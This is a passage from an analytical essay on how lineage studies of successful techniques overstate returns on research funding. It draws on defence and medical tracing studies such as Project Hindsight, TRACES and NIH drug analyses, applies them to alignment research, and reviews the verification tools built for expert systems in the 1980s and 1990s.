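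Luck makes the rate harder to judge. If each line has an independent 2% chance of success, an agency that funds 50 lines has a 36% chance of no successes. One that funds 200 has about a 2% chance of none and a 9% chance of fewer than the two it needs to break even. Two equally skilled agencies could therefore end up with very different records, and historians will presumably write about the luckier one. Scherer and Harhoff say that a programme must often support many projects to be reasonably confident of a notable success, and that even then results remain highly variable because the payoffs are so unequal.

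Skewed payoffs also don't guarantee a big winner. The National Research Council estimated that the department's fossil-energy programmes from 1978 to 1986 cost $6.0 billion and produced $3.4 billion in economic benefits. The later programmes, up to 2000, cost $4.5 billion and produced $7.4 billion. These figures exclude the value of cleaner air, which the committee estimated separately and which might change the conclusion. On economic benefits alone, a supporter who defended the early programmes by saying that research payoffs are skewed would have been defending a loss.

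Comparing all the benefits of innovation with all the money spent on it avoids selecting cases. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) do this for the whole economy and conclude that, even on conservative assumptions, the benefits are many times the costs. This is much better evidence that research pays than any number of success stories. But their result is an average over every kind of innovation, and the return on publicly funded AI research could be well above or below it.

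### What the failures had in common with the successes

A funder also has to choose between kinds of research, and for that it needs to know what the failed lines of work were like, as well as the total cost.

In his history of reinforcement learning, Barto credits the freedom his group had to work for years without pressure. Suppose that three of the four successful public lines had ten years of funding with no deadlines. A historian who studied only those four could not tell whether such funding helped, because that depends on how many of the 200 lines had it. If 150 had it, 3 in 150 of them succeeded and so did 1 in 50 of the others. Both rates are 2%, so the funding made no difference. If only 50 had it, the rates are 6% and 0.7%, and the funding looks very valuable. If 190 had it, the rates are 1.6% and 10%, and the funding looks harmful, although a single success among ten lines is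 weak evidence.

Such histories make bold research look especially good. Suppose bold lines of research succeed one time in a hundred and produce $1 billion, while modest lines succeed half the time and produce $30 million. If each line costs $10 million, bold research breaks even on average and modest research returns $1.50 for every dollar spent. Yet a list of the most valuable techniques would contain only bold research, and a reader might conclude that a funder should always be bold. Slightly different numbers would make that conclusion correct without changing the list.

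The National Research Council could judge which kinds of energy research had worked because it also examined disappointing programmes. It found that rushing technologies into large demonstrations, as the department did when it tried to make liquid fuel from coal, tended to cause cost overruns and generally yielded little for the money. Modest projects in the building industry did far better, perhaps because that industry innovated little on its own. A study of the compressors, ballasts and windows alone could have shown that small projects succeeded, but it would have provided no evidence that large ones did worse.

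### Which techniques count as successes

Even a historian who knows the full cost still has choices to make, and each can change the result.

One choice is which successes to list. If a public sponsor such as NSF lists its own achievements, all of them must trace back to public science.

The hit rate also depends on what counts as a success. If the historian in the invented example also counted four minor techniques from other public lines, worth $20 million each, the hit rate would double from 2% to 4%, but the return would rise only from 2 to 2.04. Someone could therefore make public research look more reliable by lowering the standard, or more wasteful by raising it, with little change in the return.

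The historian then has to put a value on each success. The National Research Council found that the Department of Energy had overstated the benefits of its window glass by failing to compare it with the next best technology. Similarly, the value of RLHF is how much better chatbots are with it than with whatever developers would have used instead, which is much less than the total value of chatbots.

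### Which ancestors get named

Techniques usually have several ancestors, and the more of them a historian names, the more likely it is that at least one had public money. If public agencies pay for 30% of a field's research, and the historian picks ancestors without regard to who paid, then naming one ancestor per technique will give 30% of techniques public ancestry. With five ancestors, the chance that at least one is public is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. With ten, it is 97%. This calculation treats the ancestors as independent, which they won't quite be, but it shows that a figure of 80% could arise in a field where private money paid for most of the research.

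When a technique has several ancestors, their sponsors can also count the same payoff several times. Suppose instead that each of the four public techniques in the invented example had five ancestors, in separate lines with different sponsors. If all five sponsors take full credit for a technique worth $1 billion, they report $5 billion in benefits between them. Each line cost $10 million, so each sponsor reports a return of 100. But the five lines together cost $50 million and produced one technique, so their joint return is 20.

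The return on all 200 lines is still 2, and the overstatement is still a factor of 50, but it now has two causes. Leaving out the failures multiplies the return by 10, and counting each payoff five times multiplies it by another 5. The public has gained nothing extra, but the hit rate has risen from 2% to 10% because 20 lines now count as ancestors.

Giving each sponsor a fifth of the credit would make the shares add up to $1 billion, but there is no reason to think the five contributions were equal. Another approach is to ask what would have happened without each line. If the technique needed all five, each sponsor can truthfully claim the full $1 billion, because the technique would not exist without the line it funded. That figure is right for someone deciding whether to cancel one of the lines, but the five claims still add up to $5 billion. If another group would soon have done the work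 of any one line, each sponsor can claim only the value of the time it saved, and the claims may add up to much less than $1 billion.

The National Research Council faced this problem and found no reliable way to measure the department's share in most of its cases, so it assumed that the department's money had brought each innovation to market five years early. For the window glass, this reduced the estimated savings from $37 billion to $8 billion. Five years is a guess, but a more plausible one than full credit. The committee also stressed that energy-efficiency standards and financial incentives had helped get the new products into homes, so some of the same savings could be credited to the standards.

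### How far back the tracing goes

The last choice is where to stop tracing. Two studies of the same 356 drugs, which US regulators approved from 2010 to 2019, gave opposite impressions of how much the drugs owed to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs approved* stopped at the patents that protect each drug from competition. It found NIH-funded patents for only 34 drugs, or 10.9% of those in the patent listings it used. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* (Cleary, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) went back to published research on each drug or on its target, the molecule the drug acts on, and found NIH-funded research behind 354 of the 356, or 99.4%.

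The 99.4% figure is mainly evidence that the NIH funds research very widely. Cleary and colleagues' search for 217 targets returned 1.9 million papers, nearly 9,000 per target, and about a fifth of them had NIH funding. A search this wide would probably find NIH-funded papers on almost any subject in medicine, including subjects that never produced a drug.

The same pattern appears within a single study of a larger set of drugs. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports that 7.1% of the 557 drugs approved from 2000 to 2023 had a direct link to NIH-funded work through their patents, while 59.4% had a patent that cited at least one NIH-funded publication. To examine how a 40% smaller NIH would have affected medicine, the researchers identified the grants that the NIH had ranked lowest and would presumably have cut. Of the 557 drugs, 51.4% had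 a patent citing research from those grants.

A patent that cited four NIH-funded papers at random would have an 87% chance of including one from the bottom 40%, so this doesn't necessarily show heavy dependence on the lowest-ranked research. The researchers warn that a citation does not mean the drug could never have existed without the cited work. When they applied a stricter test, requiring at least a quarter of a patent's citations to be to the lowest-ranked research, 11.7% of the drugs passed. Clancy, one of the researchers, says in a summary, *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, that the findings illustrate the "foundational role" of NIH support. That may be true, but the findings start from drugs that reached the market and don't show what share of the lowest-ranked grants contributed to one.

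Tracing further back should also raise the cost, since it includes more research. Cleary and colleagues are unusually careful about this. They count $187 billion of NIH spending on the 356 drugs and their targets, most of it on the targets. They then add an estimated $75 million per successful drug for the NIH's spending on failed clinical trials. Because one target can lead to several drugs, they also calculate the cost with basic research spending divided among those drugs, which lowers the average from about $1.5 billion to about $600 million per drug.

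Even so, they include the basic research only for targets that eventually had an approved drug. The NIH has surely paid for research on many other molecules that looked promising but led to no treatment, and the calculation omits that spending.

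## What did studies in defence and medicine find?

Studies that traced successful weapons and treatments backwards found plenty of earlier research behind them, but disagreed sharply about how much of it was basic research, done to gain knowledge without a particular use in mind. Studies that followed medical research forwards found that roughly one promising result in twenty reached approved use. These findings can both be true, because the first group of studies looked at what research came before a success, while the second measured how often promising research succeeded.

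### Project Hindsight

In 1965 the US Department of Defense set out to learn what it had gained from its research spending. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of scientists and engineers compared 20 pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile, a transport aircraft and a naval mine, with the equipment each had replaced. The teams listed what was new in each one and looked for the research behind each new feature.

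The teams divided this research into events, each running from a new idea to the first demonstration that it could work. One component might depend on a single event or a long chain of them. The teams counted only events after the Second World War and spent about three months on each piece of equipment. They found 100 to 150 contributions to most of the systems, more than they could examine in detail, and documented 710 events in all.

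They classed 91% of the events as research in technology, such as work on rocket propellants or missile guidance, and the rest as research in science. Within science, they found very few cases in which undirected research, done simply to extend knowledge, had led to a feature of a weapon. Directed research, on a problem that somebody needed to solve, typically took nine years to reach a design. Some undirected research took 20 years or more.

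Project Hindsight included a figure for total spending, which most lineages lack. The department spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion in the same fields. If every dollar had been equally useful to weapons designers, the department would have paid for about 60% of the events, but it paid directly for more than 85%. Per dollar, its money contributed to about three times as many events as other money did. This is unsurprising, since the department was paying for weapons research and the teams looked only at weapons. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the $10 billion led to nothing.

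Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, acknowledged that the method covered only successes, so the working conditions it linked with useful research would not guarantee success elsewhere. But he then reasoned that other ways of managing research must have failed at least slightly more often, because they had led to less research that anybody used. That doesn't follow, since those approaches may have produced fewer of the 710 events simply because fewer projects tried them.

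### The reply from the National Science Foundation

Isenson's group released early results in 1966, which alarmed supporters of basic research. According to the journalist Daniel Greenberg, a draft described the contribution of recent undirected research as "very small", and the wording became gentler after NSF and the Office of Science and Technology raised concerns. NSF also commissioned its own study, TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science), from the Illinois Institute of Technology.

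The TRACES researchers chose five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (compounds that early computers used for memory) and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique in chemistry. They sorted events mainly by motive. Non-mission research was a search for knowledge without special regard to its use, mission-oriented research aimed at a specific application, and development covered prototypes and engineering design.

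They set no cut-off date, and some of their histories go back to the 1850s. The history of ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895, covers work on telecommunications, ceramics and magnetism, and ends with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

About 70% of the events in TRACES were non-mission research, and this research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Critics of Hindsight had already complained that it covered too short a period to capture the benefits of basic research, and the TRACES findings seemed to confirm this.

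We can check how much the period matters by applying a 20-year limit to the TRACES figures. Twenty years before the innovation, about 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission, and the limit would keep 21 of them. It would also keep at least 62% of the other 30, or about 19, and perhaps nearly all of them, since development work tends to come late. The non-mission share would fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%, which is still far above the 9% of events that the Hindsight teams classed as science.

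The rest of the gap probably comes from other differences in method. The Hindsight teams studied improved versions of existing weapons and excluded whatever the older version already used, while the TRACES researchers studied things that were new. The first video recorder was probably closer to basic science than a second-generation missile. TRACES also left out engineering done after the point of innovation. In Hindsight, 41% of the events behind the Lance missile and 60% of those behind the Minuteman II happened after development of the missile had begun. Each TRACES team also decided for itself which events were non-mission research, without detailed common rules.

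Hindsight's short period also has defenders. They point out that the teams found fewer events as they went back towards 1945, and argue that the number should have risen if much important research lay just before the cutoff. This is a reasonable argument, but older events are also harder to find because people forget things and lose files.

Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at NSF, severely criticized how Hindsight used events. The most important objection was that the teams had counted every event equally. Only a handful of events came from basic science, but one of them was the creation of the transistor, which changed what weapons could do and how engineers built them. Kreilkamp also thought the project should have made more use of historians and management experts. But Kreilkamp largely ignored TRACES, which also counted events and is open to the same objection.

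Isenson agreed that events differed in value. He thought basic research had been comparatively valuable wherever it did reach a weapon, as in solid-state electronics. He added that the uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law in the 20 systems would far outnumber the recent events. The small share of events that were scientific could easily account for much of the value. If each was worth ten times as much as a technological event, that 9% would account for half of the total.

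The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering had also hoped to calculate a return on research, but had not managed it by the time of the final report. One difficulty was that more than 80% of the events had uses in more than one weapon system, so there was no simple way to divide the credit. The new features also worked in combination, and nobody could say what each would have been worth alone.

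Each sponsor got a result that suited it. Defence officials, who needed weapons, learned that research with a purpose is productive, and NSF, which funded non-mission research, learned that non-mission research is. This could have happened without any dishonesty, because the result depends heavily on choices that have no single right answer. But both groups started from things that had worked, so neither result shows how often research succeeds.

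### Heart and lung medicine

In the 1970s, Julius Comroe, a respiratory physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist, extended the argument to medicine. They had criticised President Lyndon Johnson's administration for favouring applied research. They surveyed scientists on which advances in heart and lung medicine had mattered most, then identified the key articles behind them. In 1976 they reported that 41% of the key articles described work that had no clinical aim at the time, and that 62% came from basic research.

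*Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* (Greek and Greek, 2010) collects much of the later criticism. Greek and Greek are not neutral, since they oppose the use of animals in basic research, which Comroe and Dripps strongly supported. But many of the objections come from other people.

Basic research made up 62% of the key articles, but only 41% of the articles had no clinical aim, so at least 21% must have been basic research with a clinical aim. Comroe and Dripps evidently counted some research as basic even when it had a use in view.

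Richard Smith, later the editor of the British Medical Journal, pointed out in 1987 that Comroe and Dripps had left out the discovery of what smoking does to the heart and lungs, which he considered the most useful thing most doctors treating those organs had learned. That discovery came from studying patients, so including it would have reduced the share of basic research. Another critic, Farrar, complained that Comroe and Dripps had not made clear whose opinions they surveyed or how they defined a key article. By some estimates, about half of their questionnaires went to scientists who did basic research.

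In 2003 Jonathan Grant and colleagues repeated the original study with a revised method based on publication records. They found that between 2% and 21% of the research behind clinical advances was basic, which agreed with an earlier figure of 8% from a study of clinical guidelines. They called the original study "not repeatable, reliable, or valid".

Grant and colleagues compared their result with the 40% that they said Comroe and Dripps had found for work without a clinical aim. Comroe and Dripps's figure for basic research was 62%, so the disagreement looks even wider than Grant and colleagues suggested. But some of it may come from the broad definition that Comroe and Dripps used, and it would be rash to assume that the two results measure the same thing.

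The dispute mattered because people cited Comroe and Dripps to argue for more money. British research councils had raised their spending on basic research from £444 million in 1991–92 to £769 million, or from 42% to 61% of civil research and development. Grant and colleagues did not claim that the 1976 study had caused the increase. The councils couldn't have used Grant and colleagues' figures to predict what the extra money would achieve either, because Grant and colleagues, like Comroe and Dripps, started from advances that had happened and worked back.

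### The Walter Reed list

Hindsight and the medical studies left out failures because they started from successes. Alving (2021) used a written rule to exclude failures from *Walter Reed Army Institute of Research (WRAIR)*, a list of the laboratory's achievements. Alving, who had worked at this US Army medical institute for fifty years, chose 34 achievements from 1970 to 2014, including malaria drugs, a meningitis vaccine and a system for storing blood.

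Alving's criteria include early clinical trials that contributed to the eventual licensing of a product. They exclude unsuccessful phase 3 trials (the large trials that normally precede approval) and earlier trials of products that went no further. Alving says he left out "with reluctance" the institute's first human trials of several candidate vaccines, including ones against Zika and Middle East respiratory syndrome.

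The rule separates research projects that were very similar when they began. The list includes the institute's first human test of the Ebola vaccine that Merck later brought to market, but not its trials of other candidates against Ebola. The scientists who ran those trials were doing the same kind of work for the same reasons, and couldn't have known which candidate would succeed.

Alving gives an estimate that 33.4% of candidate vaccines against infectious diseases eventually win approval. At that rate, about two candidates would fail for every one that succeeded, counting only vaccines that reached human trials. The institute had an authorised staff of 798 in 1990 and produces hundreds of papers and technical reports each year. We can't tell from the list alone whether thirty-four achievements is an excellent record for such an institute.

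Alving helpfully states the rule and calls his selection subjective. Most collections of success stories apply much the same rule without stating it. He also stops in 2014 to allow time for results to emerge, and his example of amifostine, a drug that protects healthy tissue during radiotherapy, shows why that matters. Chemists at the institute first made it in the 1950s, but the US did not approve it until 1995, so a list drawn up in 1990 would have missed it.

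### The 101 promising papers

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and two colleagues chose which research to follow before looking at what came of it. They searched about 25,000 articles published from 1979 to 1983 in six leading journals of basic science, picked out 101 that clearly promised a major use in treating or preventing disease, and then checked what had become of each promise. Ioannidis, one of the colleagues, later summarised the results in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (2006).

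By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the 101 technologies in published randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. Nineteen had a positive result in at least one trial. Five had reached licensed use, and one was in wide use.

The widely used one was ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs that doctors prescribe for high blood pressure. Tracing back from these drugs would lead to one article whose promise came true and miss the other hundred.

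Five out of 101 is a hit rate of 5%, but with such small numbers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Some of the 74 technologies without a trial may also have needed more time. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* (Weber, 2013) cites earlier research showing that discoveries that led to a treatment took a median of 24 years to reach their first highly cited study in people.

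The choice of denominator makes a much bigger difference. Crowley, whom Greek and Greek quote, divides the one widely used class of drugs by all 25,000 articles and gets 0.004%. That figure is a poor measure of success, because most of those articles had promised no treatment. Crowley also says about 100 articles led to a clinical trial, apparently confusing the articles that made promises with the 27 that led to trials.

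The 5% figure counts a paper as a success only if the technology it promised came into use, so a paper that merely helped someone develop a different treatment counts as a failure. On the other hand, these were confident papers in the best journals, and ordinary papers would presumably have done worse.

Greek and Greek conclude that results like these cast severe doubt on the value of basic research for finding treatments. But a low hit rate doesn't show that basic research has little value, since ACE inhibitors alone have been worth a great deal. The study also has no comparison group of applied research, and a clinical idea from 1980 might have had the same one-in-twenty chance of success.

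Because the study included failures, the researchers could compare them with the successes. Papers with an author from industry were about ten times as likely to lead to a trial, and papers with industry funding were three times as likely. A company can pay for trials that a university can't afford. But companies may also join projects that already look likely to work, so the figures don't prove that a company's involvement would have made the other projects succeed.

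Ioannidis describes another such comparison, of 1,026 drugs that researchers had tested in animals as treatments for stroke. The drugs that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals about as much as the drugs that never reached people, so something other than these results must have determined which ones went ahead. A historian who studied only the drugs that reached human trials might conclude that they advanced because of their good results in animals.

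### Treatments that researchers tested in animals

A more recent study, *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024), covers many more diseases. The team collected 122 reviews of how well treatments carry over from animals to people, covering 367 treatments for 54 conditions. For each treatment, they looked for the first animal study, the first study in people, the first randomised trial and any official approval.

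Fourteen of the 367 treatments (4%) had received approval. To allow enough time for treatments to progress, the team separately analysed the 281 whose first animal study was at least ten years old. The table shows how far those 281 had progressed, with separate figures for four disease groups.

| Disease group | Treatments | Reached any study in people | Reached a randomised trial | Won approval |
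|---|---|---|---|---|
| All diseases | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Circulatory, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Musculoskeletal | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |

Circulatory disease accounts for well over half of the treatments but at most two of the approvals. Without it, the overall approval rate would be about 10% instead of 5%. The imbalance may be partly due to a single review of cardiac arrest that covered 190 drugs. The overall approval rate therefore depends heavily on which fields are in the sample, and the groups other than circulatory disease are too small to give reliable rates.

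Ineichen and colleagues name selection bias as the first and most important limitation of their work. People may be more likely to review how well treatments carry over in fields where some treatment has already succeeded. If so, the 5% figure is too high. The study follows treatments forwards, but the reviewers who supplied the list of treatments may already have known how some of them had turned out.

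The team also compared results in animals with results in people for 62 treatments that had at least five animal studies. About 79% of the animal studies were positive, as were 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomised trials. The team puts the agreement between animal and clinical studies at 86%, and suggests that treatments may carry over to people more successfully than has been claimed. But this comparison leaves out treatments that were never tested in people, so agreement could be high among those that were even if few treatments are approved overall.

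For 49 treatments, the first published animal study came after the first clinical trial. Unless earlier animal work went unpublished, animal research can't have led to those trials. A historian who looked for related research without checking the dates could easily have credited the animal studies.

### Nobel Prizes and ordinary papers

The best comparison of the two methods is in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* (2019), which uses the same measure for both. Hutchins, Davis and colleagues at the National Institutes of Health wanted to predict which papers would influence medicine. They counted a paper as having made progress if a clinical trial or guideline later cited it.

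They first checked whether this measure was unfair to fundamental discoveries. They took the papers behind the 24 Nobel Prizes in Physiology or Medicine from 1995 to 2018 and found clinical citations for 23 of the 24 discoveries. The exception was the work on circadian rhythms, the body's daily cycles.

They then followed all the 1995 articles in PubMed, the main index of medical literature, to the end of 2014. By then, trials and guidelines had cited 25% of them. For research articles, excluding reviews and other items, the figure was 18%.

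Working back from the prizes gives a success rate of 96%, and working forward from all research articles gives 18%. Part of the difference arises because the prizewinning papers were much more important than most. But a reader who knew only the Nobel figure would badly overestimate a typical paper's chance of reaching clinical research. The share of papers that lead to useful treatments is also well below 18%. A citation from a trial is weak evidence of use, and Hutchins and colleagues compare it to a shot on goal that may not score.

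They also found that clinical citations were about twice as common for papers on people (30%) as for papers on animals or cells (14%). These figures understate the influence of basic research because they count only direct citations. Weber sorted PubMed articles by whether they were about animals, cells, people or some mixture of these, and found that only 10% of citations ran directly between categories at opposite ends of this scheme. Basic findings mostly reached clinical research through studies in between.

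A sponsor would also want to know how often grants succeed, which can't be worked out from the rate for papers alone. Suppose a grant leads to five papers, each with an 18% chance of being cited by a clinical trial or guideline. If those chances are independent, about 64% of such grants will have at least one paper with such a citation. With ten papers per grant, the figure is 87%. Papers from the same grant tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figures would be lower, but the success rate still rises with more papers. For whole lines of research, with hundreds of papers each, it might approach 100% by this very generous standard.

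### What carries over to software

Tracing alignment techniques involves the same choices that divided Hindsight and TRACES. Someone who compared a chatbot with the previous version, as the Hindsight teams did with missiles, would probably find that nearly all the differences came from recent engineering in company laboratories, which would make public science look almost irrelevant. If they instead set no cut-off date and traced the techniques back to 1662, as Lambert and colleagues did, public science would look indispensable.

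In some ways Hindsight is a closer model for software than the medical studies are. A chatbot, like a missile, combines many advances, and it is hard to judge the value of any one of them apart from the others. A drug is usually a single substance with a known effect, so it is easier to link to particular research.

The medical hit rates do not apply to alignment research. A drug needs expensive trials and a regulator's approval, and many candidates fail because they are unsafe or because nobody will pay for the next trial. An AI developer can test a new training method on a small model in days and needs no licence to use it. The share of alignment research that reaches use could therefore be much higher than 5%. It could also be lower, since researchers can publish methods so easily that there may be many more weak ones.

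Waiting times from research to use also differ. In Ineichen and colleagues' study, approved treatments took a median of ten years to get from the first animal experiment to approval. Christiano and colleagues published their version of RLHF in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with a later version, in 2022. But Sutton's dissertation on temporal-difference learning dates from 1984. A ten-year follow-up might be long enough to judge a training method but far too short for the theory behind it.

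The biggest practical problem is knowing when a method has come into use. Medical researchers can consult published trials, clinical guidelines and lists of approved drugs. A software method can spread through shared code, or through an engineer who changes jobs, without leaving a citation. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep many details of their training private. An investigator who followed a set of alignment projects forwards could easily record some as failures while a company was using their results.

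## What came of research on verifying expert systems?

This research produced tools that found real faults in working expert systems, but few developers used the tools, and expert systems went out of favour in the 1990s. Today's main alignment techniques work on a very different kind of program, and the checking methods probably contributed little to them.

An expert system is a computer program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. Engineers typically interviewed the specialist and wrote down what they learned as if-then rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis". The rules make up the knowledge base, and a separate part, the inference engine, applies whichever rules fit the facts of a case. The conclusion of one rule can satisfy the condition of another, so the program can link many rules in a chain.

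### Why reliability worried NASA

In the late 1980s, NASA hoped expert systems would take over some of the space station monitoring that would otherwise require many ground staff around the clock. Johnson warned in *Validation of Highly Reliable, Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, that many of the proposed systems would kill people if they failed. A system that only advised a pilot could be just as dangerous, because the pilot would have no time to examine its reasoning in an emergency. Yet there was no credible way to show that such systems were safe enough for critical use.

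The usual ways of checking software didn't help much. Reviewers could read each rule, but they had trouble foreseeing how the rules would interact. Developers often didn't know exactly what an expert system should do until they had built it, so they had no clear standard to test it against.

*Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems* (1995), a draft Federal Highway Administration handbook on road engineering software, adds that an expert system can be wrong even if its rules contain no errors, because the specialists' knowledge is incomplete. An expert system also lacks common sense, so it may give a ridiculous answer with no sign that anything is wrong, and a user who isn't an expert may not notice.

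Safety researchers today similarly want evidence that an AI system will behave acceptably before anyone relies on it. Johnson separated how well a system should perform from what it must always or never do to remain safe. She called the safety rules minimum competency requirements, and they had to be precise even if the performance goals were vague. The same distinction would be useful for a chatbot, since its developers can't define a perfect answer to every question but can name some things it should never do.

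### Four anomalies in a small rule base

Many of the tools looked for suspicious patterns that can occur in any set of rules, whatever the subject. Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a survey of North American research up to about 1994, defines four of these patterns, or anomalies:

1. Redundancy: removing a rule would make no difference to the final conclusions in any possible case.
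2. Ambivalence: some possible case leads to conclusions that can't hold together.
3. Circularity: a chain of rules can lead back to its own starting point.
4. Deficiency: some possible case should lead to a conclusion but doesn't.

An invented example with five rules for a spacecraft's coolant pump contains all four. The program receives pressure and temperature readings, reports any leak and recommends what to do with the pump.

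1. If the pressure is low, there is a leak.
2. If there is a leak, stop the pump.
3. If the pressure is low, stop the pump.
4. If the temperature is high, keep the pump running.
5. If the pump should stop, there is a leak.

Rules 2 and 5 form a loop, because rule 2 stops the pump if there is a leak and rule 5 infers a leak if the pump is stopped. Some checkers couldn't complete their other checks until someone removed such loops, so we can begin there. A pump may need to stop for reasons other than a leak, so the engineer deletes rule 5. We can then try the other four rules on every case.

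| Pressure | Temperature | Rules that apply | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Normal | 1, 2, 3 | Leak; stop the pump |
| Normal | High | 4 | Keep the pump running |
| Low | High | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Leak; stop the pump; keep the pump running |
| Normal | Normal | None | None |

When pressure is low and temperature is high, the program recommends both stopping the pump and keeping it running. This is called ambivalence, and a checker can detect it only if somebody has declared the two instructions incompatible. When both readings are normal, the program recommends nothing, which is a deficiency if it should always give an instruction.

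The table doesn't show the redundancy directly. The engineer can delete rule 2 or rule 3, but not both. Without rule 3, low pressure still implies a leak by rule 1, and the leak still stops the pump by rule 2. Without rule 2, rule 3 still stops the pump.

Real rule bases are too large for a table like this. Each input can be true, false or absent, so in the worst case a checker has to test 3^n combinations for n inputs, or about 850 billion for 25 inputs. A checker called KB-Reducer avoided most of this work by recording only the smallest sets of inputs that lead to each conclusion. For the pump, it would record "low pressure" as the way to reach "stop" and "high temperature" as the way to reach "keep running". Both can happen at once, so it would report a possible contradiction. On a real system with 570 rules, KB-Reducer generated 35,000 combinations and took ten hours.

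### Harmless anomalies and consistent mistakes

Someone then had to decide whether each anomaly mattered. In the pump example, the designers may have intended the program to recommend nothing when all is well. The contradiction may also be harmless if the inference engine always acts on rule 2 first and ignores any later instruction.

Preece gives this second kind of case as the main reason many anomalies turned out not to be faults. The tools analysed rules as logical statements, but in most real systems the order in which the program applied the rules also affected the result. O'Keefe and Preece, in *The Development, Validation and Implementation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, add that some anomalies are intentional, while others only make a program slower or harder to maintain.

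A rule base can also pass every check and still be wrong. Suppose the engineer deletes rule 3 and replaces rule 4 with "if the pressure is normal, keep the pump running". Each case now leads to exactly one instruction, and none of the four anomalies remains. But if a high temperature at normal pressure means the motor is burning out, the program will consistently give the wrong advice.

Johnson made the same point when she warned that consistency checks could find only a limited number of error types specified in advance. Better logic wouldn't have solved this because, as O'Keefe and Preece point out, even if developers could prove that a program met its written requirements, the requirements might be mistaken. AI developers face a similar problem when they train a model to pursue a badly stated goal.

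### The tools and who paid for them

Before 1982, developers mostly tested an expert system by running sample cases and judging the answers. The first evaluations of two systems, MYCIN for diagnosing infections and XCON for configuring computers, missed flaws that mattered once people tried to use them. In 1982 a group at Stanford University wrote a tool that looked for redundant, conflicting and missing rules in ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on cancer treatment. Preece says it is generally considered the first checking tool.

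The most ambitious successor was the Expert Systems Validation Associate (EVA) from Lockheed, the aerospace company. Preece dates the project to 1986–93, although he elsewhere gives 1985–1990 for Lockheed's checking tools overall. Its developers wanted it to check any expert system in any programming language. Gilstrap, in *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems*, describes 11 tests that EVA offered, including checks of a system's logic and the automatic creation of test cases.

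EVA translated each rule base into a common logical language and tried to prove properties of it. To test rule 3 in the pump example, it would remove the rule, assume low pressure and try to derive "stop the pump" from the other rules. If it succeeded, rule 3 was redundant. The method worked, but the translation captured only the logical content of the rules, and EVA never came close to checking every kind of system.

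By the time of Preece's survey, Lockheed had stopped developing EVA, and nobody inside or outside the company was using it. One of the main reasons was that its developers had written it in Prolog, which made it hard to move to other computers. EVA's failure as a product doesn't show that the idea behind it was wrong.

KB-Reducer was one of two other tools that did better. Allen Ginsberg created it at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, and Boeing later helped extend it. AT&T never used it in its operations, but by the time of the survey Boeing had checked seven of its own expert systems with the third version and found various faults. The tool took a lot of computation to run, and its developers thought it would be more practical if it rechecked only the parts of a system that had changed.

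COVER, short for "comprehensive verifier", began in Britain as a checker for a medical system. Preece and his colleagues at Concordia University in Montreal developed it further between 1989 and 1992 under a contract with Bell Canada. They used it to find faults in systems from Bell Canada, NASA, the manufacturer 3M and the British health services. The simplest checks found the largest share of the faults, which suggests that many of the benefits didn't depend on the most advanced research. Preece was assessing his own tool, but the faults were in other organisations' systems.

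The strongest evidence came from an experiment by the contractor SAIC, in which people looked for faults in two expert systems from the nuclear industry. Those who had an anomaly detector did significantly better than a control group. SAIC also assessed 134 techniques for testing ordinary software and found that they could cover every part of an expert system except the knowledge base, leaving a gap for the new tools to fill.

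The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute, an electricity industry body, paid for SAIC's work. DARPA funded a faster version of EVA's checker, and NASA and the Federal Highway Administration supported their own research. But Boeing and AT&T developed KB-Reducer, and Bell Canada paid for much of COVER, so only part of this research was public science. Counting all of it as a public failure would overstate the public's losses.

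### What NASA and IBM found in practice

A tool can work well for its developers and still make little difference to ordinary practice. *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*, by Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert, reported a survey by NASA and IBM of sixty expert-system projects, mostly in aerospace. V&V stands for verification (checking that a system meets its specifications) and validation (checking that it does the job people need).

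Seventy people replied, nearly all of them developers. Fifty-two percent of the systems had no documented requirements. About three-quarters of the systems were less accurate than expected, and 62% were less accurate than the human expert. Even so, 96% of those who gave an opinion thought their system was at least as reliable as typical conventional software. These figures are mostly developers' estimates of their own systems, so they are better evidence of how people worked than of how accurate the systems were.

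The missing requirements limited what research on checking could do. A tool can look for contradictions in a system without a description of what the system is for, but it can't show that the system meets requirements nobody has written down. Gilstrap likewise gave the lack of requirements as the main reason people had seldom verified expert systems.

Kelley and colleagues also examined 50 of NASA's software-checking requirements for the planned space station Freedom. They concluded that 34 could apply to expert systems much as they did to other software, while 16 were unusually difficult or impossible to meet. Much of the difficulty came from how people developed expert systems. Some began as prototypes that nobody intended to rely on and gradually came into regular use.

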